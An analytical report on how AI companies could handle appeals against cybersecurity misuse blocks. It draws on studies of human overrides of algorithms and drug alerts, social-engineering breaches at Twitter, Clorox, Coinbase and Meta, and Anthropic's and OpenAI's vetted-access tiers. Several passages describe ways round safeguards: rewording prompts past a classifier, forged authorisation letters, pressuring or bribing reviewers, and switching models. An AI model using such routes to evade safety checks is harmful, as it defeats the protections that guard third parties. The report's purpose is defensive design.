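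An AI company has trouble telling when it has wrongly granted or wrongly refused an appeal, because successful attackers keep quiet and a tester whose appeal fails can't prove she would have used the answer responsibly. The company could use the bail study's method by assigning appeals to reviewers at random and comparing reviewers who grant similar shares of them. But that method relies on detecting most of the misconduct among people who are released, as a court does when a defendant fails to appear. If the company detects only three in ten cases of misuse, a reviewer with a detected misuse rate of 3 percent has an actual rate of 10 percent.

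This wouldn't affect the ranking of reviewers if the company detected the same share of misuse for each of them. But an attacker skilled enough to fool a careful reviewer is probably also better at avoiding detection afterwards, so the careful reviewer's record would look cleaner than it should. To check for this, the company could add test appeals to the queue, unannounced, some with genuine authorisation letters and some with forged ones, and count how many of each kind its reviewers approve.

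## Experiments on whether people override at the right moments

Override records don't show what would have happened if an official had decided differently. Experiments come closer to showing this because researchers control who sees the machine's advice and, in some studies, already know the right answer. Researchers look for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. A reviewer with automation bias would leave the penetration tester blocked after the hospital had confirmed her contract, while one with algorithm aversion would lift too many correct blocks.

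### People who know no more than the score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through a website for small paid tasks. Each read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Court records showed whether the defendants had done either. A randomly chosen group also saw a computer's risk score for each defendant.

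Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, so they would have done better by copying it. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

Participants earned about as much for accuracy as they would have by giving the same answer every time. They could earn up to $2 and earned $1.54 on average across both groups. Under the payment formula, answering "50 percent" every time would have earned $1.50. Answering "30 percent" every time would have earned about $1.58, if the defendants in the experiment broke their release terms as often as those in the wider dataset.

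Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

If people who don't see the score estimate 40 percent, the score is 60 percent, and people who see it estimate 50 percent, its influence is 0.5, because 50 is halfway between 40 and 60. When the score was higher than the estimates of people who hadn't seen it, it had 25.9 percent more influence on estimates for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to go above the score for black defendants. The formula behind the score didn't use race, so the participants introduced this difference themselves.

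The participants were members of the public, and they had almost nothing to base an override on, because the profiles they saw contained only the five facts the computer used, plus race and gender. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer who has information the computer lacks, such as one who has phoned the hospital.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, repeated the exercise with loans as well as bail and tried several ways of showing the score. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were without the score, but people didn't adjust their reliance on it to how well it performed in any version. An AI company that shows its reviewers a misuse score might therefore get better decisions on average without getting better overrides.

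Seeing a risk score may also change how much weight people give to risk compared with other goals. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS abstract of a talk by Chen, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many government decisions have to balance risk against other goals, so better predictions don't necessarily produce better decisions. A reviewer who sees "misuse risk: 82" at the top of a file may give too little thought to how a refusal would harm the tester.

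### Professionals who follow advice selectively

Professionals have similar trouble. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a study, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, of 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had behaved in a real task. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

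Despite that warning, people were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still changed the results. People who decided alone tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI tended to favour men, so their frequent overrides did not correct its main fault.

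One reason may be that the generic AI was also better at predicting performance, so participants had a financial incentive to follow it. In later interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. An AI company's reviewers might do the same if their employer wants a large customer to renew.

Gaudeul and colleagues build partly on experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. People followed the prediction about equally often whether they were told it came from an algorithm or a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In a second experiment that also varied the teacher's ethnic background, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat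 and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits what they already believe. They didn't find it in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, which took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair. The affair may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

Selective adherence would be hard to spot in an appeals queue because each decision would look reasonable on its own. A reviewer who distrusts freelancers might accept the classifier's block on a freelancer but question its block on a bank's security team that submitted the same evidence. The company could test for this by sending reviewers files that differ only in who the applicant is.

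### Trials in working agencies

The most encouraging result comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial at a child-protection agency in Colorado. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a risk score like the one used in Allegheny County. They didn't have to consult or follow the score, but they looked it up in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

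Hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29 percent, among children whose scores the teams could see. The teams chose better among families with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings show they focused more on the new allegation, the other children in the household and who had custody. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time for what the caller had just reported.

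The score left out the current allegation, and the workers knew this. Before the trial, they had practised on examples in which the score would mislead them. A child with no history would score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, though state law required an investigation. The score would be high for a child with a long history, even if the latest call described nothing that counted as abuse or neglect.

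Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated every child above a certain score. They concluded that this rule probably wouldn't have helped, because the workers were already identifying high-scoring children who would come to little harm. The teams also did better in their comparison with an algorithm acting alone, but that estimate is imprecise. The hospital results are weaker because the researchers decided after registering their plan to focus on children referred in the first year, though they report that the main findings hold for the whole sample.

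*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a risk score provided more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials found that a score can help staff who keep the final say. In Northampton County, supervisors with the score gave more help to high-scoring children, whereas in Colorado the score seems to have improved the use of other information.

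Both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who didn't, and everyone kept their discretion, so the trials can't show what an override is worth. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) did remove some discretion in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, they randomly assigned analysts to get their case lists either from managers or from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Suggested completion dates, which left people free to decide, raised it by about 4 points. This supports using software to advise people instead of replacing them. But the managers presumably knew the analysts they were assigning work to, and finishing a case on time doesn't mean deciding it correctly.

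These results are better than usual. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, concludes that people working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone. The Colorado teams had a fresh account of what was happening to the child, which the algorithm lacked, and several people to discuss it. A company that gives its reviewers only the blocked prompt and the classifier's score shouldn't expect the same benefit.

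### Doctors who can click past a warning

Hospitals have far more experience with experts overriding safety software. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the computer shows an alert, which the doctor can usually dismiss by clicking and giving a reason. The person the safeguard stops therefore holds the override, much as Bianco would like network defenders to hold it.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

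Hospitals can't tell from the override rate alone whether doctors are choosing well, so a high rate doesn't show that doctors are careless. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts matter. A doctor who overrides exactly the other 80 makes no mistakes, while one who overrides 80 at random dismisses about 16 of the alerts that matter. Researchers who judged whether overrides were appropriate have found anywhere from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent of them inappropriate, though some of this spread may reflect different definitions.

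Doctors' stated reasons for overriding drug alerts don't show whether the overrides were right either. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92 percent of them. The two most common reasons, which together made up about 60 percent, were that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. A doctor who does so has heeded the warning, even though the computer records an override. Other doctors may pick the first option on the menu just to close the window.

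Many alerts should be dismissed. Pharmaceutical Press cites a study of an emergency department in which only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right 93 percent of the time but missed all 28 appropriate ones.

Even so, alerts seem to do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of several kinds of prescribing alert, and 58 of them found an improvement in prescribing. The randomised trials, which were stricter, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, which improved in seven. An alert that most doctors dismiss can still be worthwhile if it leads the others to change a dangerous prescription.

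### An alert that doctors could barely override

A hospital whose doctors dismiss most alerts might make an important one harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial in more detail. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the comparison group, a pharmacist phoned to warn anyone who ordered both drugs, as was already normal practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order.

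A clinician could still get past the refusal by calling the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the second route, which involved no pharmacist, to lift only seven alerts during the study.

| | Computer refuses the order | Pharmacist phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts (in the phone group, orders that would have triggered one) | 194 | 148 |
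| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

The block was very effective at changing what clinicians ordered, although the effect faded after the first three months. But it delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. If all four were among the 52 patients whose orders triggered alerts, the block delayed treatment for one in 13 of those patients.

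The university's ethics board had at first doubted that it was ethical to deny the comparison group an alert that seemed so obviously useful. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check monthly for unintended effects. After six of the planned seven months, the board stopped the trial to protect patients in the alert group. None of the four patients came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

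Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block did more harm than good, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many suffered from the interaction. The board could identify four patients affected by the block but didn't know how many bleeds it had prevented. It may have made the right decision, but people can give more weight to a block's visible harm than to benefits they can't see.

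The trial's measure of success also had a flaw that an AI company could easily copy. It counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes, so a doctor who gave up on an antibiotic the patient needed would have counted as a success. If an AI company counts every abandoned request as prevented misuse, it will also count requests from honest testers who gave up.

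These clinicians had an override that took only a phone call to a specialist, but four patients still went without a drug they needed. An override is therefore not enough if it depends on a busy person noticing the problem and pursuing it. When a safeguard repeatedly blocks a vetted customer doing urgent work, such as responding to the Hugging Face break-in, the AI company's staff could contact the customer.

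### Conditions that help or hurt reviewers

**Training.** Few of these experiments varied the reviewers' training or working conditions, so much of the evidence on the effects of either is indirect. The Colorado workers had practised on misleading scores, helped to design the tool and knew what it left out, but we can't tell from the trial which of these mattered. The bankers and personnel staff asked for clearer guidance on when to override. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that human operators "know what to do" as a common mistaken assumption about oversight.

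Just telling reviewers that a system is flawed seems to achieve little, as the warning about the generic AI showed. Examples of specific failures may work better. A company could show its reviewers that the classifier blocks a harmless log full of attack commands but allows a polite request for the same commands.

Explaining how the machine reached its result is a popular remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Gaudeul and colleagues showed people how much each characteristic had counted for or against an applicant, but participants still followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that participants in their experiment didn't learn to disregard bad recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In the tester's case, a list of the words that triggered the classifier would probably help less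 than a reminder that the classifier has no access to her contract.

Repeated alerts seem to wear people down. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30 percent with each additional alert during a patient visit. If a doctor accepted half of the alerts at first, three more would lower the rate to about 17 percent. Visits with many alerts may also involve more complicated patients and more irrelevant warnings, so fatigue may not explain the whole fall. In either case, the practical advice is to remove useless alerts before blaming the people who dismiss them.

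Earlier studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on a machine. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, but they divided the work, with one person looking up records while another took notes, and they had to agree on a decision. An AI company could organize urgent reviews similarly, though it would need more staff for each case.

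De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they must answer to others for their decisions. Whom they answer to matters too, since elected bail judges became more cautious before a vote without making better decisions. Reviewers should answer for wrongly keeping blocks as well as wrongly lifting them, preferably to someone who checks the evidence behind a sample of their decisions.

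### When the applicant may be lying

None of these experiments included applicants who were told to deceive the reviewer. The defendants' profiles came from court records, and the job applicants had actually done the task the researchers used to measure their performance. Some callers to a child-protection hotline probably lie, but the Colorado trial's results don't show how well the teams detected the lies.

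This limits even the best evidence. The Colorado teams seem to have improved because they paid closer attention to the caller's allegation. A caller couldn't easily alter the official records used to produce the score, but could say anything in the allegation. In an AI company's appeals process, the tester's letter is like the allegation. Paying close attention to it helps a reviewer recognise an honest tester, but could also lead him to believe a well-prepared impostor.

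Overrides that work among colleagues may also fail with strangers. The Philadelphia clinicians could lift the block by stating that a patient needed the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia, and they did so only seven times. They had little to gain from lying, and the hospital knew who they were. If an AI company let users lift a block by choosing a reason from a menu, attackers would soon learn which reason to choose.

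Handling mostly genuine appeals doesn't prepare reviewers to spot forged ones. If 98 of every 100 appeals are genuine, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98 percent of the time and may gradually stop checking. A company could send its reviewers unannounced test appeals, some with forged authorisation letters, and have a random half of the reviewers confirm each authorisation with the client while the rest judge the documents alone. It should also vary the proportion of forgeries, because reviewers who know that half the letters are fake will be more suspicious than they would be in their normal work.

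Such a test should also include pressure from the applicant on the reviewer. In experiments on automation bias, time pressure tends to make people accept the machine's decision. But an impostor who phones a support agent and says that a hospital is under attack uses time pressure to make the agent reverse the machine's decision.

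## Security incidents in which staff were deceived or bribed

Criminals already deceive and bribe support staff at ordinary companies. In the best-documented incidents, they wanted staff to reset a password, change an account's contact details or look up a customer. These powers resemble an override because they let one employee give someone access that the software would otherwise deny.

### Twitter's support tools

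On 15 July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other public figures and promised to double any bitcoin that people sent them. They made over $118,000. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the state regulator's investigation, which found that the hackers had phoned Twitter employees, pretended to work in its IT department, and persuaded four of them to give up their logins. Twitter required proof of identity besides the password, but some employees approved the hackers' login attempts.

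Hackers deceived Twitter employees to gain access to the internal tools that support staff used to fix users' accounts. Twitter (2020) reported that the hackers used those tools to target 130 accounts, posted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36. The first employee they deceived couldn't use the tools, according to TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*. The hackers used that employee's login to read internal pages about Twitter's systems, then targeted colleagues who had more access.

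Former Twitter employees said that more than 1,000 people, including some contractors, could have made the changes that let hackers take over accounts, according to Inquirer's *More than 1,000 people at Twitter had ability to aid hack* (2020). Twitter declined to comment on the figure. It had already limited access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group of staff, after a rogue employee briefly deleted Donald Trump's account. Claims Journal (2020) suggests that this could explain why the hackers took Joe Biden's account but not Trump's, though they may not have tried to take Trump's.

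The regulator found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and monitoring, and no chief information security officer. After the attack, Twitter cut staff access to its tools and gave employees more security training. It also moved all employees to hardware security keys in less than three months, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Clorox's outsourced help desk

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, had paid the IT company Cognizant to run its help desk for over a decade. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports Clorox's allegation that an intruder phoned the desk several times on 11 August 2023, posing as an employee. By Clorox's account, the agent reset two passwords and the employee's second login check, and later changed the phone number that received login codes. The intruder then got the desk to reset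 the login checks of someone in IT security, whose account had much wider access.

Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes Clorox's written procedure for password resets. Agents had to send callers to a self-service tool or, if that wasn't available, ask for the caller's username and manager's name. After a reset, they had to e-mail both the employee and the manager. Clorox says the agent did none of this. If so, the software let an agent reset a password without following the procedure.

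The procedure was fairly weak, since an outsider can often find a username and a manager's name. The e-mail to the manager might have worked better, but the agent responsible for sending it was the one the intruder had just deceived. According to Clorox, the help desk also made six changes to one employee's logins in one day. A system that counted changes per account could have stopped the later ones and alerted a supervisor.

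Clorox noticed the intrusion after three hours but had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. It puts the damage at $380 million and has recovered $100 million from insurers. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow service, which it "reasonably performed", and blames Clorox's own security. Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that in March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue, which leaves open who was at fault.

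### Marks and Spencer

The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) has disclosed less about how intruders got in. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, said the intruders entered on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. He didn't say whom they deceived or which check failed.

Norman stressed that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. If each person had a 1 in 100,000 chance of letting an intruder in during a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39 percent. Training can lower the individual risk, but a company of this size also has to limit what an intruder can do once inside.

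M&S discovered the intrusion two days later and shut down many of its systems to contain it. It expected to lose about £300 million in profit before insurance. Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show that adjusted profit fell by about £210 million, even with £100 million of insurance money. Together, these amounts roughly match the estimate, although the attack wasn't the only influence on profit that year. The adjusted figure excludes £131.3 million in costs related to the incident.

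When M&S began restoring its systems, it banned remote working on them and required staff to work inside a protected data centre. It also replaced the provider of its IT service desk that summer, but Retail Gazette's *M&S ends IT contract* (2025) quotes M&S as saying the process began in January, before the attack. The change is therefore poor evidence that the old provider was to blame.

### Coinbase's bribed agents

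Hackers bribed support agents at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who were contractors or employees outside the US, for customer data and then demanded $20 million from the company, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that they got the data of more than 69,000 customers. Criminals used it to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to transfer their money. Coinbase estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

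The agents could cause this loss just by looking customers up. They did not need the power to move money or reset an account. They earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so a bribe of $10,000 would have been more than two years' pay. An attacker who wanted a misuse safeguard lifted could offer a support agent a similar bribe.

Coinbase's monitoring caught some agents opening customer data without a business reason, and the company dismissed them months before the extortion attempt. It realised only later that these cases were part of a single campaign, according to the filing that CyberScoop quotes. Coinbase then spent more on detecting corrupt insiders, added safeguards for high-risk transactions, and planned a new support hub in the United States.

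### Meta's AI support agent

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant that could help Facebook and Instagram users resolve account problems (Tangermann, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, 2026). Within weeks, hackers were using Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool to take over other people's Instagram accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system sent a password reset link to the e-mail address a person supplied without checking that it was the one on the account.

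The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and that Meta discovered on 31 May. The count may be somewhat too high because Meta's method includes some people who may have been recovering their own accounts. According to SecurityWeek, the hijacked accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Meta says the hackers couldn't log in if the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

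Meta maintains that the AI tool worked as intended and that the bug was in separate code. That may be true, but the tool could start a reset for anyone who asked, and only the faulty code checked the address. The fault exposed an average of about 460 accounts a day for over six weeks, whereas a deceived agent, as in Clorox's case, can help only one caller at a time.

Meta disabled the tool the same day, cancelled the outstanding links, and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. An AI company that uses its own model for customer support could make the same mistake, so it should build identity checks that the model can't skip and test them separately from the model.

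### What each control guards against

Verification through a second channel means contacting the person a requester claims to be by a route the requester didn't supply, such as a phone number already on file. It catches impostors who have learned that person's personal details. But it fails if the impostor can change the contact details first, so requests to change a phone number or e-mail address need a stricter check than most other requests.

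In 2021 Apple and Meta reportedly gave customer data to hackers who had forged emergency requests from police, some of them sent from hijacked police e-mail accounts. US law allows a company to give police such data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A genuine police address is weak evidence that a request is genuine, so staff need to phone the police force on a number they have found themselves. The call delays the response when the emergency is real.

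Hardware keys are small devices that employees need to log in and that don't work on fake websites. They address the weakness at Twitter, where staff approved logins for the hackers. Google had no confirmed account takeovers in the year after it made keys compulsory for staff, according to 9to5Mac (2020). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare also requires them, but it needs a separate offline process for employees who lose theirs. Otherwise, attackers could phone the help desk and persuade staff to issue a replacement key.

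**Least privilege** means giving each employee only the access their job requires. This reduces the number of people worth deceiving or bribing and the damage any one of them can do.

Two-person approval is most useful against bribery. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, told Claims Journal that Twitter should require it for key changes to accounts with more than 10,000 followers. If one agent in 100 would take a bribe and a computer picks the second approver at random, the chance that both are corrupt is about 1 in 10,000. If a corrupt agent can pick a friend as the second approver, the chance may be closer to 1 in 100. Two-person approval helps less against deception, because two honest people can believe the same forged letter.

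Alerts and waiting periods work best together. The account holder learns of a requested change from the alert and can object during the waiting period, before the change takes effect. Clorox's procedure had only the alert, which agents were to send after the reset. The software should send alerts automatically, to the old contact details as well as any new ones.

The controls would have helped to different degrees in the four cases where the failure is reasonably clear:

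| Control | Twitter | Clorox | Coinbase | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second channel | Yes, if staff had called IT back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hardware keys | Yes | Only if the desk couldn't replace them | No | Yes, for users who had them |
| Least privilege | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little, since one tool served everyone |
| Two-person approval | Perhaps not, since the hackers had several logins | Probably | Not for routine lookups | Only if the second person checked the address |
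| Alert and waiting period | Probably | Probably | No | Probably |

Some of these controls work poorly for misuse safeguards. An alert to the account owner would expose a thief who takes over an approved penetration tester's account and asks for wider access, but it doesn't help when a malicious user requests an override on his own account. In that case, the company can still check with the client he claims to work for, provided it finds the client's contact details itself. Two-person approval still works against a corrupt agent, but an override granted after a waiting period would be of little use to a team responding to a live attack.

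### The person who is really locked out

These controls all take discretion away from support staff, and the incidents are a good reason to do so. But the controls also hurt people with genuine requests. Someone who has lost her phone can't answer a call to the number on file, so she fails the same check as an impostor. She may reach a support agent who believes her but has no power to help. The penetration tester would have the same problem if her contact at the hospital were on holiday.

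Twitter faced this trade-off in 2020. Staff had used their access partly to help people who were locked out of their accounts. When Twitter restricted that access, it apologised that it would be slower to deal with account problems and reported tweets. Meta had also built its recovery tool to help locked-out users. Disabling the tool stopped the hackers but also removed one way for honest users to recover their accounts.

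To reduce this harm without giving agents the final decision, a company could let them open a case, collect evidence and send it to a specialist who must reply by a deadline. An impostor who deceived the agent would gain only a review by someone better able to detect the deception. Honest users would still have to wait, and the process works only if the company employs enough specialists to meet the deadline.

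### How often deception succeeds

None of these incidents shows what share of deceptive requests succeed. TechTarget quotes the New York regulator as saying that some Twitter employees reported the hackers' calls while at least one believed them, but gives no total. If two help desks each had one breach in a year, the headlines would look the same even if impostors had called the first desk 10 times and the second 1,000 times, which would make their success rates 10 percent and 0.1 percent.

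Like the government inquiries, these reports mostly cover the worst cases. A company may have to notify regulators about a major breach, but not about an impostor who failed or an honest customer who never regained her account.

Even without a base rate, a company can estimate a check's value under different assumptions. If a help desk handles 50,000 resets a year and suffers one loss the size of Clorox's every ten years, the loss averages $760 per reset, or $76 if it happens once a century. A phone call that costs $5 and prevents most such losses would pay for itself in either case. Refusing all resets by phone is harder to justify, because the company would also need to know how many honest people it would turn away and how much that would harm them.

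## What AI companies' own rules say about who can lift a safeguard

OpenAI tells applicants rejected from its cybersecurity programme that "Support cannot override a verification decision", and its support agents can't explain the checks behind the result either. They have far less power than the agents who, by Clorox's account, reset its passwords for an intruder. OpenAI and Anthropic grant standing exemptions to people and organisations that pass vetting in advance. At larger customers, an administrator then decides which colleagues may use the exemption.

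### Anthropic's cyber programme

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic now runs three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
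| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense Access requires the least evidence. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and describes its security work. It must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the passwords that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will also require a login method that resists phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

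Red Team Access is harder to get. A penetration-testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or credit for a recent entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house team must show that its employer has an established security programme, for example by pointing to a paid bug bounty that has run for a year, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every applicant for this tier must attest to controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices.

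Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certifier's page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Research on strategic classification supports this preference, because a forger would have to get into somebody else's records.

Under these rules, the hospital's letter wouldn't be enough to get the penetration tester access, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. Her firm would need Red Team Access and then a separate approval to use it for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on the second in about a week. Both reviews together would take three weeks if Anthropic met its targets, but Red Team reviews are running late.

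If she works for herself, the only program she can apply for as an individual is Defense Access, and penetration testing isn't among its listed uses. A one-person company could still qualify for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit, but not through the small-firm route, which requires two certified testers.

To get Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government, but doesn't say whether the government can veto an applicant or only advise. An earlier version of the rules, also from October, let members of Project Glasswing, a previous access scheme, move into this tier without new approval for current models.

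That version also lists reasons for refusal that an applicant can do little about, so a reviewer may reject an honest applicant despite believing everything it says. Anthropic considers whether a country's laws could force an organisation to hand over its access, and whether somebody could divert the capabilities to other uses. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

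Anthropic prohibits some work in every tier, including extortion, the mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. An approved team may test a power grid's defences but can't use the model to shut the grid down. Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a tester who asks about pathogens faces the same blocks as anyone else.

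### What administrators control

An administrator submits the organisation's application and usually has to turn access on after approval. On Anthropic's enterprise plan, administrators assign access by role. In its developer console, they assign it by workspace, a separate area for one project or team. On the smaller Team plan, everyone in the organisation gets access automatically.

Administrators can extend the exemption to colleagues but can't broaden what it covers, much like the agent in Holmström's model. A security firm's administrator can't approve a colleague for something outside the tier, and in the two higher tiers she can add only members of the team named in the application.

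The seat limits can also disrupt honest teams. In the developer console, every organisation administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until its numbers are back within the limit. A manager who makes one more colleague an administrator could therefore cut off a test in progress, though the organisation can restore access itself by removing someone.

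Anthropic requires data retention by default so that it can monitor approved users for misuse, though some organisations in the programme are exempt. It also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, so staff can look at what an approved account has been doing. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Refused applicants and wrong blocks

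Applicants Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. The current rules mention no appeal. An older version, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, had an "Appeals" section with a form for reporting problems, and in it Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake. Reapplying may work as well as an appeal when the applicant left out a document, but it gives no second opinion to someone who thinks the reviewer misread the first application.

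Approved users who are still wrongly blocked have had a better way to appeal. In its approval e-mail of September 2026, Anthropic included a form for escalating the problem and promised its team would review the specific block. It set no deadline for answering, so a tester in the middle of a job would probably reword her request or use another model, as the German developer did.

Anthropic's Safeguards team detects violations, enforces the rules and hears appeals against its own account bans. A different employee may handle the appeal, but the company doesn't promise this. OpenAI takes appeals through an online form, or through its help-centre chat if the user had no e-mail about the decision, according to its *Why did I receive a warning about my account*.

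Anthropic's Usage Policy holds some customers to a stricter standard than Anthropic applies to its own blocks. A company that uses Claude to help decide on loans, for example, must have a qualified person review each recommendation, with authority to change it, before acting on it. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a blocked prompt does less harm than a refused loan and that blocks are too numerous to review one by one, but that argument is weaker for a ban, which can stop someone's work altogether.

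### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Daybreak is OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and its trusted access scheme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access "as an exception", but doesn't say who grants it or why.

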